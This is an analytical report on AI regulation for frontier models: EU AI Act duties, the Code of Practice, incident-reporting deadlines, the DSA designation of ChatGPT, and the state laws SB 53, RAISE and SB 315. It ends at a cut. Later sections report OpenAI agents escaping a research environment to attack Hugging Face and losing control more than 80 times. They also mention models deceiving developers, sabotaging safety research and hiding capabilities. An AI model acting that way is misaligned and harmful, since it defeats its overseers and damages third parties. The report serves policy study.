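The company must update the report when something materially undermines its conclusion, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company itself is making the change, it must finish the update before customers receive the new version. It must also provide an update for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless that model has not changed, qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or will have a more capable successor within a month.

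Small and medium-sized companies can write a less detailed report. A start-up that trained a very large model would otherwise have to produce as much documentation as Google.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The Code replaces this with fixed deadlines, which are shorter for incidents that could spread quickly or affect many people.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
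|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and indirect involvement counts. The Code requires companies to check sources such as press reports, social media and incident databases, so that they can't avoid the deadlines by not looking. They must also make it easier for users and downstream providers to report problems.

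The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, what part the model played and what the company is doing about it. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Samwald and colleagues note that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company does not have to file a separate report for a near miss, but may have to revise its Model Report because of one.

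### What the public sees

The AI Office sees far more of this process than the public. It receives the full framework, the full Model Report and the incident reports, and can ask for further records of how the company made its decisions. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office has received such information since August 2025 and discussed it with providers in "technical compliance dialogues". The confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets in the first tier also apply here.

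Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Each signatory makes that judgement first. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would help people defeat the safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. The Code does not require anyone to publish incident reports.

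Outside researchers may reveal more, since they can publish what they find. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exception applies. Signatories cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing users' private data, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. However, signatories select the evaluators, using criteria that they must publish.

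### The example firm's second model

The firm from the earlier examples plans its 120-billion-parameter successor. Suppose that it reserves the chips on 1 March 2027 and calculates that training will take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. It plans to start training on 22 March and to release the model on 7 June. If it uses all the time it has at each stage, its schedule looks like this:

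| Date in 2027 | What the firm must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Notified the Commission |
| 12 April | Approved its safety framework |
| 19 April | Given the AI Office the framework |
| 7 June | Provided the Model Report and released the model |
| 7 December | Updated the Model Report, unless an exception applies |

The firm has to notify the Commission a week before training starts. It could contest the classification in the notification, but it cannot wait for an answer, because its framework is due four weeks later.

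Training takes 25 days and ends in mid-April. If the evaluations begin on 19 April and last 20 business days, they end in mid-May, leaving the firm about three weeks to interpret the results and fix any problems. The firm should therefore look for outside evaluators before or during training.

The provider cannot avoid outside evaluation by comparing the new model with its 70-billion-parameter model, because that model came out in September 2026, after the Code, and as a first-tier model never went through the full process. The new model could serve as the reference for a later model that is no more capable.

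Suppose the tests show that the successor can find and exploit software flaws well enough to reach a tier in the framework for which the firm has no safeguards ready. The firm might respond by limiting the relevant abilities to vetted security companies. It must then test whether attackers can get around this restriction. If they can, and the firm finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it has to postpone the June release.

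If a more capable model is already free to download, the Code's security commitment does not apply, and a provider only has to show that its protection is adequate under Article 55.

Finally, suppose the firm learns on 2 August that criminals used the model in a serious breach of a bank's computers. Its first report is due by 7 August. If the attack had instead caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the report would be due by 4 August. Either way, the firm would have to consider whether the incident undermined the reasons it gave in June for releasing the model.

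### The two sets of duties compared

The table compares what the Act requires of all providers with what it adds for systemic-risk models. Where the Act leaves the details open, the table uses the Code.

| | All providers (Articles 53 and 54) | Systemic-risk models (Articles 52 and 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
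| What the provider must produce | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy, a training-content summary and, for providers outside the EU, a mandate for a representative | A notification, extra technical documentation and incident reports; under the Code, also a safety framework and Model Reports |
| Who sees it | The public sees the training-content summary; authorities and downstream providers see the documentation meant for them | Mainly the AI Office; the public may see summaries |
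| Must the provider change its conduct? | Mostly no, apart from complying with copyright law | Yes: it must test the model, reduce its risks and secure it, and under the Code it must hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable |
| How precise is the standard? | Fairly precise, with set fields and numerical cut-offs | Precise on deadlines; otherwise based on terms such as "adequate", "acceptable" and "state of the art" |
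| Does open release exempt the provider? | Partly: it must still have the copyright policy and publish the training-content summary | No |

Most first-tier duties require a company to make true and complete statements. If the example firm reports the training compute of its 70-billion-parameter model, the AI Office can check that figure against the firm's records of chips and training time. The firm does not have to show that the model is safe. If tests found that the model could help a novice break into company networks, Article 53 would require the firm to document that result but would not stop it from releasing the model.

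If the 120-billion-parameter model produced the same result, the firm would have to judge whether the risk was acceptable and, if it was not, reduce the risk or hold the model back. The AI Office has to assess the firm's evidence and reasoning, including the criteria the firm wrote for itself, because it cannot check that judgement against a record of chip-hours. Two companies with equally capable models could reach different decisions, and each could argue that it had followed the Code.

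The standard also changes over time. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as research and technology that go beyond best practice. A test that meets the standard when one model is released may be out of date by the next release. This lets the rules keep up with the technology without new legislation, but providers can be less sure they have complied than they can with a transparency duty such as listing the top 10% of domains they scraped.

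### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

OpenAI has separate systemic-risk duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The DSA sets stricter rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in this category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

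The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a hybrid service, because it can search the web while answering users' questions. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the risks that the service and its algorithms will spread illegal content or harm minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security.

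The paper *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* treats the risk duties in the DSA and the AI Act as a single distinctive approach to regulation. Both laws require companies to look for the harms they might cause and decide how to reduce them. But the DSA's extra duties depend on how many people use a service, while the AI Act's depend on how capable a model is. A weak model inside a very popular search engine could therefore trigger only the DSA's extra duties, and a powerful model with few users could trigger only the AI Act's.

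The DSA also gives outsiders more access than the AI Act does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and keep a public repository of the advertisements it shows. Vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Under the AI Act, outside evaluators get access through the Code, which companies can choose not to sign.

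It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, but many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it can be argued that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They expect the Commission's supervision to settle the question.

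The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a company builds its own systemic-risk model into a designated service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that manages the model's risks under the DSA should be presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Loss of control over a model is probably one such risk, since none of the DSA's categories obviously covers it. The AI Act also applies to a model in any product that contains it, so OpenAI's Article 55 duties extend to models it supplies to other companies, while its DSA designation concerns ChatGPT.

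## The lawmakers' case for transparency as a minimum

The European Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament later wanted every provider to document its model and manage the model's risks. Negotiators settled on the present two tiers in the last weeks of 2023.

### From no rules to Article 28b

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) aimed to address the risks of specific uses of AI, which it sorted into four levels from minimal to unacceptable. Under this approach, a company that sells software for screening job applicants has duties because of what the software is for.

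A language model has no single purpose, so it fitted badly into rules based on intended purpose. An early draft recital, quoted in the forum post *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, provided that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Under that draft, only a company that gave such a system a regulated use would have had duties. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links the later change in approach to the rapid spread of generative AI.

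The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It accepted the idea of risk duties but postponed their content. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that become part of high-risk products. But the Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact and pass secondary legislation on how those requirements applied.

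Parliament wrote the duties into the law itself. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its new Article 28b covered every "foundation model", the usual term at the time for a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Open-source models were included. Each provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained
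- use only datasets it had examined for suitability and bias
- test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life, with independent experts taking part
- limit the model's energy use
- write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also needed safeguards against illegal output, and had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

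Parliament justified these duties by pointing to downstream providers, who had no control over how a model was developed and little bargaining power against its developer. It accepted that outside auditing was immature, so it asked for internal assessments with independent evaluators instead of certification. It also specified that the duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems.

### The tiered proposals of autumn 2023

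Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in meetings called trilogues. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reported that the Commission suggested two tiers at the October meeting. Providers of foundation models in general would follow best practices such as documentation, checks on sources and testing. The second tier would add measures such as third-party audits.

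Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the governments. Its October plan had three tiers. The first set transparency requirements for all foundation models and the second added duties for "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by AI companies. The third covered general-purpose systems "at scale". In a paper on the plan, Google (2023) asked lawmakers to use voluntary codes for the details of risk assessment and the tests for deciding which models to cover.

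A deal looked close after the trilogue of 24 October. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that Parliament had by then dropped its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model.

France, Germany and Italy objected in November and wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Developers would publish technical data sheets with information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. The Act would cover only systems and their uses. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the three governments argued that rules for models contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, and that they proposed no sanctions at first. It calls the data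 sheets model cards, which are short documents on what a model can and cannot do.

An earlier plan would have made the code binding only on the largest providers, most of them American. The Decoder reports that the three governments opposed this because customers might then trust smaller European developers less. So the strongest opponents of binding rules for models still wanted every developer to disclose the same information.

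On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, said the Council was divided and the talks had stalled. The French developer Mistral AI was complaining loudly about the cost of compliance.

### The last eight days

The Spanish presidency sent member governments a draft on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The presidency assured them that the text contained "only very limited obligations", but the draft required every provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods. Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties applied only to systemic-risk models.

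That draft set the thresholds for systemic risk at 10^26 FLOP of training compute or 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider apparently had to notify the Commission if its model met either one, so a small but popular model could have reached the upper tier.

By 6 December, when the final trilogue began, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had changed several of these points. It limited model evaluation to systemic-risk models and added a duty of adversarial testing for them. The compute threshold was 10^25, and the draft dropped the presumption based on business users. Annex XIII still lists the number of users among the criteria for designating a model. The draft also exempted open-source models from some duties.

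The table compares Parliament's position and the November draft with the law.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All models | All models | All except exempt open-source models |
| Information for downstream providers | All models | All models | All except exempt open-source models |
| Copyright policy | Not in Article 28b | All models | All models |
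| Training-data summary | Generative models; copyrighted data only | All models | All models |
| Model evaluation | All models | All models | Systemic-risk models |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | All models | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models |
| Incident reporting | Not in Article 28b | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models |
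| Quality management and registration | All models | Not included | Not included |

Article 53 requires every provider to document "the results of its evaluation", although only Article 55 requires an evaluation. The late change to model evaluation probably explains this mismatch. The November draft placed the two duties together, and the negotiators then moved the evaluation duty but not the documentation duty.

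### What each side gave up

Parliament gave up the most. It lost the requirements for risk management, evaluation, cybersecurity, quality management and registration for models below the systemic-risk threshold. In return, it got binding duties in the Act itself and a required summary of training content for all general-purpose models.

Parliament also got a lower threshold than the governments wanted. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text* (2024), the presidency's account of the deal, describes 10^25 as higher than Parliament's initial figure but lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion, so the example firm's 120-billion-parameter successor would have stayed in the first tier under the Council's threshold.

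The Council of the European Union gave up its plan to settle the duties later through secondary legislation. France, Germany and Italy had to accept legal duties on models and the possibility of fines, but they got something close to their code of conduct, since providers can show compliance through codes of practice. The Council also pointed out to the governments that the Commission could not fine model providers in the first year.

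The Commission had wanted the best practices for all foundation models to include testing, but the final minimum rules do not require it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, traces much of the deal's substance to Parliament, its structure to the Council, and other elements to the EU's earlier laws on digital services and markets.

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

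### Disclosure as common ground

Disclosure may have become the minimum because it was the one thing everyone could accept. The record supports this for documentation. Parliament's Article 28b, the Commission's best practices, the Spanish first tier and the Franco-German-Italian data sheets all required developers to describe their models. A footnote in the presidency's draft also proposed a recital on model cards. The disagreement was over whether a law or a code should require these descriptions, and what else to add.

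This reading fits the rest of the first tier less well. The training-content summary was Parliament's idea, and the 6 December draft credits Parliament with the recital that explains it. Press accounts of the three governments' paper describe data sheets that do not cover copyright or the sources of training data. The summary is therefore better understood as a concession to Parliament than as common ground.

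Model evaluation is a harder case, because it too had wide support. Parliament, the Commission and the Spanish presidency had all proposed some form of testing for every model, and even the three governments wanted developers to publish bias studies. But the negotiators dropped evaluation from the minimum in the final days, and the drafts do not record why. Pressure from the three governments is the most likely explanation, but the cost to small developers could have been reason enough.

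### The reasons in the recitals

The lawmakers gave their reasons in the Act's recitals. Negotiators finished the recitals after the deal, spending January 2024 bringing them into line with the articles, according to the Council of the European Union. To some extent, then, the recitals justify an agreement the parties had already reached. But the copyright recitals are older and appear almost word for word in the 6 December draft.

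Recital 97 of the AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes models as components that companies typically build into AI systems. Recital 101 says the law should require "proportionate transparency measures" because downstream providers depend on the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces both recitals.

This is a good reason to impose a transparency duty on nearly every model. The firm with the applicant-screening tool has the same legal duties whether the model inside took 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP to train, and either way it cannot find out for itself how the developer selected the data. The argument is weaker for a model that only its developer uses.

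Downstream providers' dependence on a model they did not make does not explain why the minimum leaves out risk assessment. Parliament had started from the same premise and concluded that developers should also test the model and reduce its risks. If a firm builds a tool for screening job applications on a model that ranks women's applications lower, the firm needs to know that, and may be unable to correct it without retraining the model. Annex XII does not list test results among the facts the firm must receive. Article 53 does require enough information for a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", so a downstream provider could argue that it is entitled to any results the developer has, but it cannot make the developer run the tests.

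### Rightsholders

Recitals 105 to 108 deal with copyright. Training requires vast amounts of text, images and other material, much of it protected. Rightsholders can opt out, but a publisher that does not know who used its website cannot tell whether a developer ignored its opt-out. The summary of training content is meant to help rightsholders and others with legitimate interests "exercise and enforce their rights".

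Of the lawmakers' reasons, copyright protection best supports a universal duty, because a developer can copy a newspaper's archive to train a small model as easily as a large one. It also explains why open-source providers have to publish a summary of their training data, since releasing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data went into it (Recital 104). Under Recital 106, the copyright policy should apply wherever in the world the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU from lower standards elsewhere.

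Parliament first proposed a summary of only the copyrighted training data, which would have required developers to work out which parts of a huge collection were protected. The final version covers all training content, but under Recital 107 it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", to protect trade secrets.

None of this has any bearing on risk assessment. A model could infringe no one's copyright and still help a criminal write malware.

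### A basis for supervision

Authorities need facts about a model before they can supervise its provider, and Recital 101 gives this as the purpose of the technical documentation. These facts are more important when the AI Office has to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Providers calculate their own training compute, so the Office needs records to check a figure just below the threshold, such as 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. It needs similar information to decide whether to designate a model below the threshold, since the Annex XIII criteria include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.

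That justifies requiring providers to keep records, and the burden is small because they only have to share them on request. But because of the open-source exemption, the AI Office has to rely on other sources or estimates for some models.

The needs of supervision partly justify leaving out risk assessment, because an office with limited staff can use basic records to look across many models and then examine a few closely. But records of size and compute are a poor guide to what a model can do. Somebody has to test a model below the threshold to find out that it is unusually good at breaking into computers, and the first tier does not require anybody to do so.

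### Proportionate duties

The lawmakers did not ask more of everyone mainly because they wanted the duties to be proportionate. Under Recital 109, compliance should be "commensurate and proportionate to the type of model provider". Small companies should have simpler ways to comply without excessive cost, and people who develop models for research or for non-professional purposes should have no duties. Recital 102 adds that open-source software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth.

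The heavier duties would be expensive for a start-up. Evaluators who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons are scarce, and hiring them makes little sense for a model that struggles to write a coherent essay. But a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model has already spent a great deal. The successor model's final training run alone took about six million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

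But the recital is about the provider's size, while the threshold is based on the compute used to train the model. A company with billions in revenue has only first-tier duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A small company whose model is above the threshold has all the second-tier duties, though it can write a less detailed Model Report.

Proportionality can also justify making a duty lighter instead of removing it. The Act already allows shorter technical documentation for small models. Lawmakers could have treated risk assessment the same way, perhaps requiring a page of reasoning and a few standard tests for a small model and months of work for a large one. The presidency's November draft came close to this by keeping evaluation for all providers and reserving mitigation for systemic-risk models. Lawmakers did not explain in the recitals why that would have been too burdensome.

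The definition of systemic risk also explains part of the lawmakers' position. Recital 110 keeps a sentence from the December draft stating that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The Act then defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models. Once lawmakers had accepted that definition, other providers had no systemic risks to assess. This reasoning is consistent but somewhat circular, and it leaves open who should deal with the other risks of an ordinary model.

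### Rules for systems and ordinary risks

The lawmakers reply that the rest of the Act covers those risks. A model does no harm until someone uses it, and the company that chooses the use is better placed to judge the danger. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must manage its risks, check its data, and design it so that people can oversee it. To do a general risk assessment, the model's developer would have to consider hiring, medicine, policing and thousands of other uses, most of which will never happen.

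Teichmann defends a similar division on the principle that each party's duties should match what it can control and foresee. The deployer controls who uses a system, for what purpose, and with what human checks. The developer controls the architecture, training data and built-in safeguards, and can foresee generic risks such as disinformation. The same principle could therefore support requiring every developer to do some risk assessment, particularly before release, when the developer has the most control.

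The reply is strongest for discrimination, medical errors and other harms that arise in regulated uses, and weaker for deliberate misuse. A fraudster who downloads a model to write convincing phishing emails will not carry out a risk assessment, and there may be no other company between the fraudster and the developer. Criminal law applies, but only to the fraudster.

Another difficulty is that an employer that uses an ordinary general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves, and may not realise it. The final Act puts more of the responsibility on whoever changes a system's purpose than the November draft did. Under that draft, if customers could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to name that use in the instructions and make the system comply with the requirements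 for it.

Timing has weakened the reply further, because the first-tier duties began in August 2025 but the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. This leaves at least 28 months in which new models are subject to the minimum without the system rules meant to complement it. Data protection, equality and consumer law apply in the meantime, but they do not require the same testing.

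### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar structure. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative AI, and to label the output. For AI systems above a compute threshold, companies must also identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

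South Korea's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's and the same as in the Council's 2023 mandate. The example firm trained its 120-billion-parameter model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have systemic-risk duties in the EU but no compute-based safety duties in South Korea.

The maximum fines differ much more. In South Korea the limit is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. They apply to companies that fail to tell users about the AI, fail to appoint a required local representative, or disobey a ministry order. A company that neglects its risk assessment would therefore normally receive an order before a fine. In the EU, the maximum for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company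 with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, more than 15,000 times the Korean maximum.

The Korean law shows that a second legislature found it workable to combine transparency duties for many companies with safety duties for a few. It is weak evidence for the EU's particular minimum, partly because the Koreans legislated six months after the EU and could draw on its example. The Korean transparency duties also resemble Article 50 of the EU's Act more than Article 53, because they require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The Korean law does not require a public summary of training data, so a newspaper has no comparable way to find out whether a developer used its website.

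## The case for disclosure alone, even for the largest models

The EU and South Korea both require the developers of the largest models to reduce severe risks. California's SB 53 instead requires them to publish how they manage those risks and to follow what they publish. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Supporters accept that the risks could be catastrophic, but argue that nobody yet knows enough to write the right precautions into law.

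### The argument for leaving the methods open

California chose this approach after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then asked a group of experts for advice.

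*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that outsiders know too little about how developers test and secure their models, and that transparency would improve accountability and give lawmakers better evidence. One of its historical examples is the tobacco industry, whose companies knew about the dangers of smoking long before they admitted them.

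Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It adopts key elements of the experts' report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. The legislature's findings in SB 53 repeat the experts' recommendations for whistleblower protection and public disclosure but omit their recommendation for outside evaluation of models.

Wiener described SB 53 as a way to understand and reduce risk while supporting innovation (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law's findings state that safety will depend on developers "taking due care" as well as on transparency, and that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

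In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish test results with each release. It also proposed making it illegal to lie about compliance. Most leading developers already published such documents voluntarily, and Anthropic wanted a law so that they could not stop as their models became more powerful.

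Tests required by law can become outdated. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to check whether a chatbot would answer dangerous questions. It would not have covered an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem, because it requires "state of the art" evaluation without naming any test. But the regulator that applies this standard may know less about the model than the company does, and signatories of the Code of Practice still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Supporters of disclosure can argue that if developers write the criteria anyway, the public should at least be able to read them.

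### How SB 53 works

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute for any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The example firm's 120-billion-parameter model would need about nine times as much compute to come under the law.

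| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
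| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency rules | No | Yes |

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack in which a gang used a model as a tool and directed every step itself would apparently fall outside the definition.

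A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews that decision and those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, draws on recognised standards, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and manages risks from its internal use of models. It must state who inside the company makes sure the process happens and when it updates the framework.

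SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum for any of them. The developer must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

Any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report giving the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. These requirements don't cover training data, which California addresses in a separate law, AB 2013.

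Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published documents, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names.

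A developer cannot punish or silence employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. This covers only those whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects others. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections matter a great deal because the law holds companies to their own promises, and outsiders often cannot see whether a company ran the tests it described.

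No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

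### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. The watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had classified the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

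OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that this model lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

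Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The complaint appears to have led to no public action by early December 2026, so no court has decided which reading was right. The case supports one of the claims for disclosure, because an outside group could compare a release with a published promise within days. That comparison has limits, because the company that writes an unclear promise is also the first to interpret it, and here whether the release complied depended on a test that did not exist.

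### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing reporting by Politico, says that SB 53 did not require it to do so.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be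 reported within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

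The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, even though breaking one's own policies is close to what SB 53 punishes. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. The state probably chose these laws partly because it wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, and SB 53's transparency rules provide only for fines.

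CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the published documents had not given the authorities enough to understand the attacks, even ten months after the law took effect.

### New York and Illinois

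New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it differs from SB 53 mainly in requiring developers to register with the state and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

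Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and departs further from California's model. It will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The other two laws don't require anyone outside the company to check its work before a problem comes to light.

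### The state laws and Article 55

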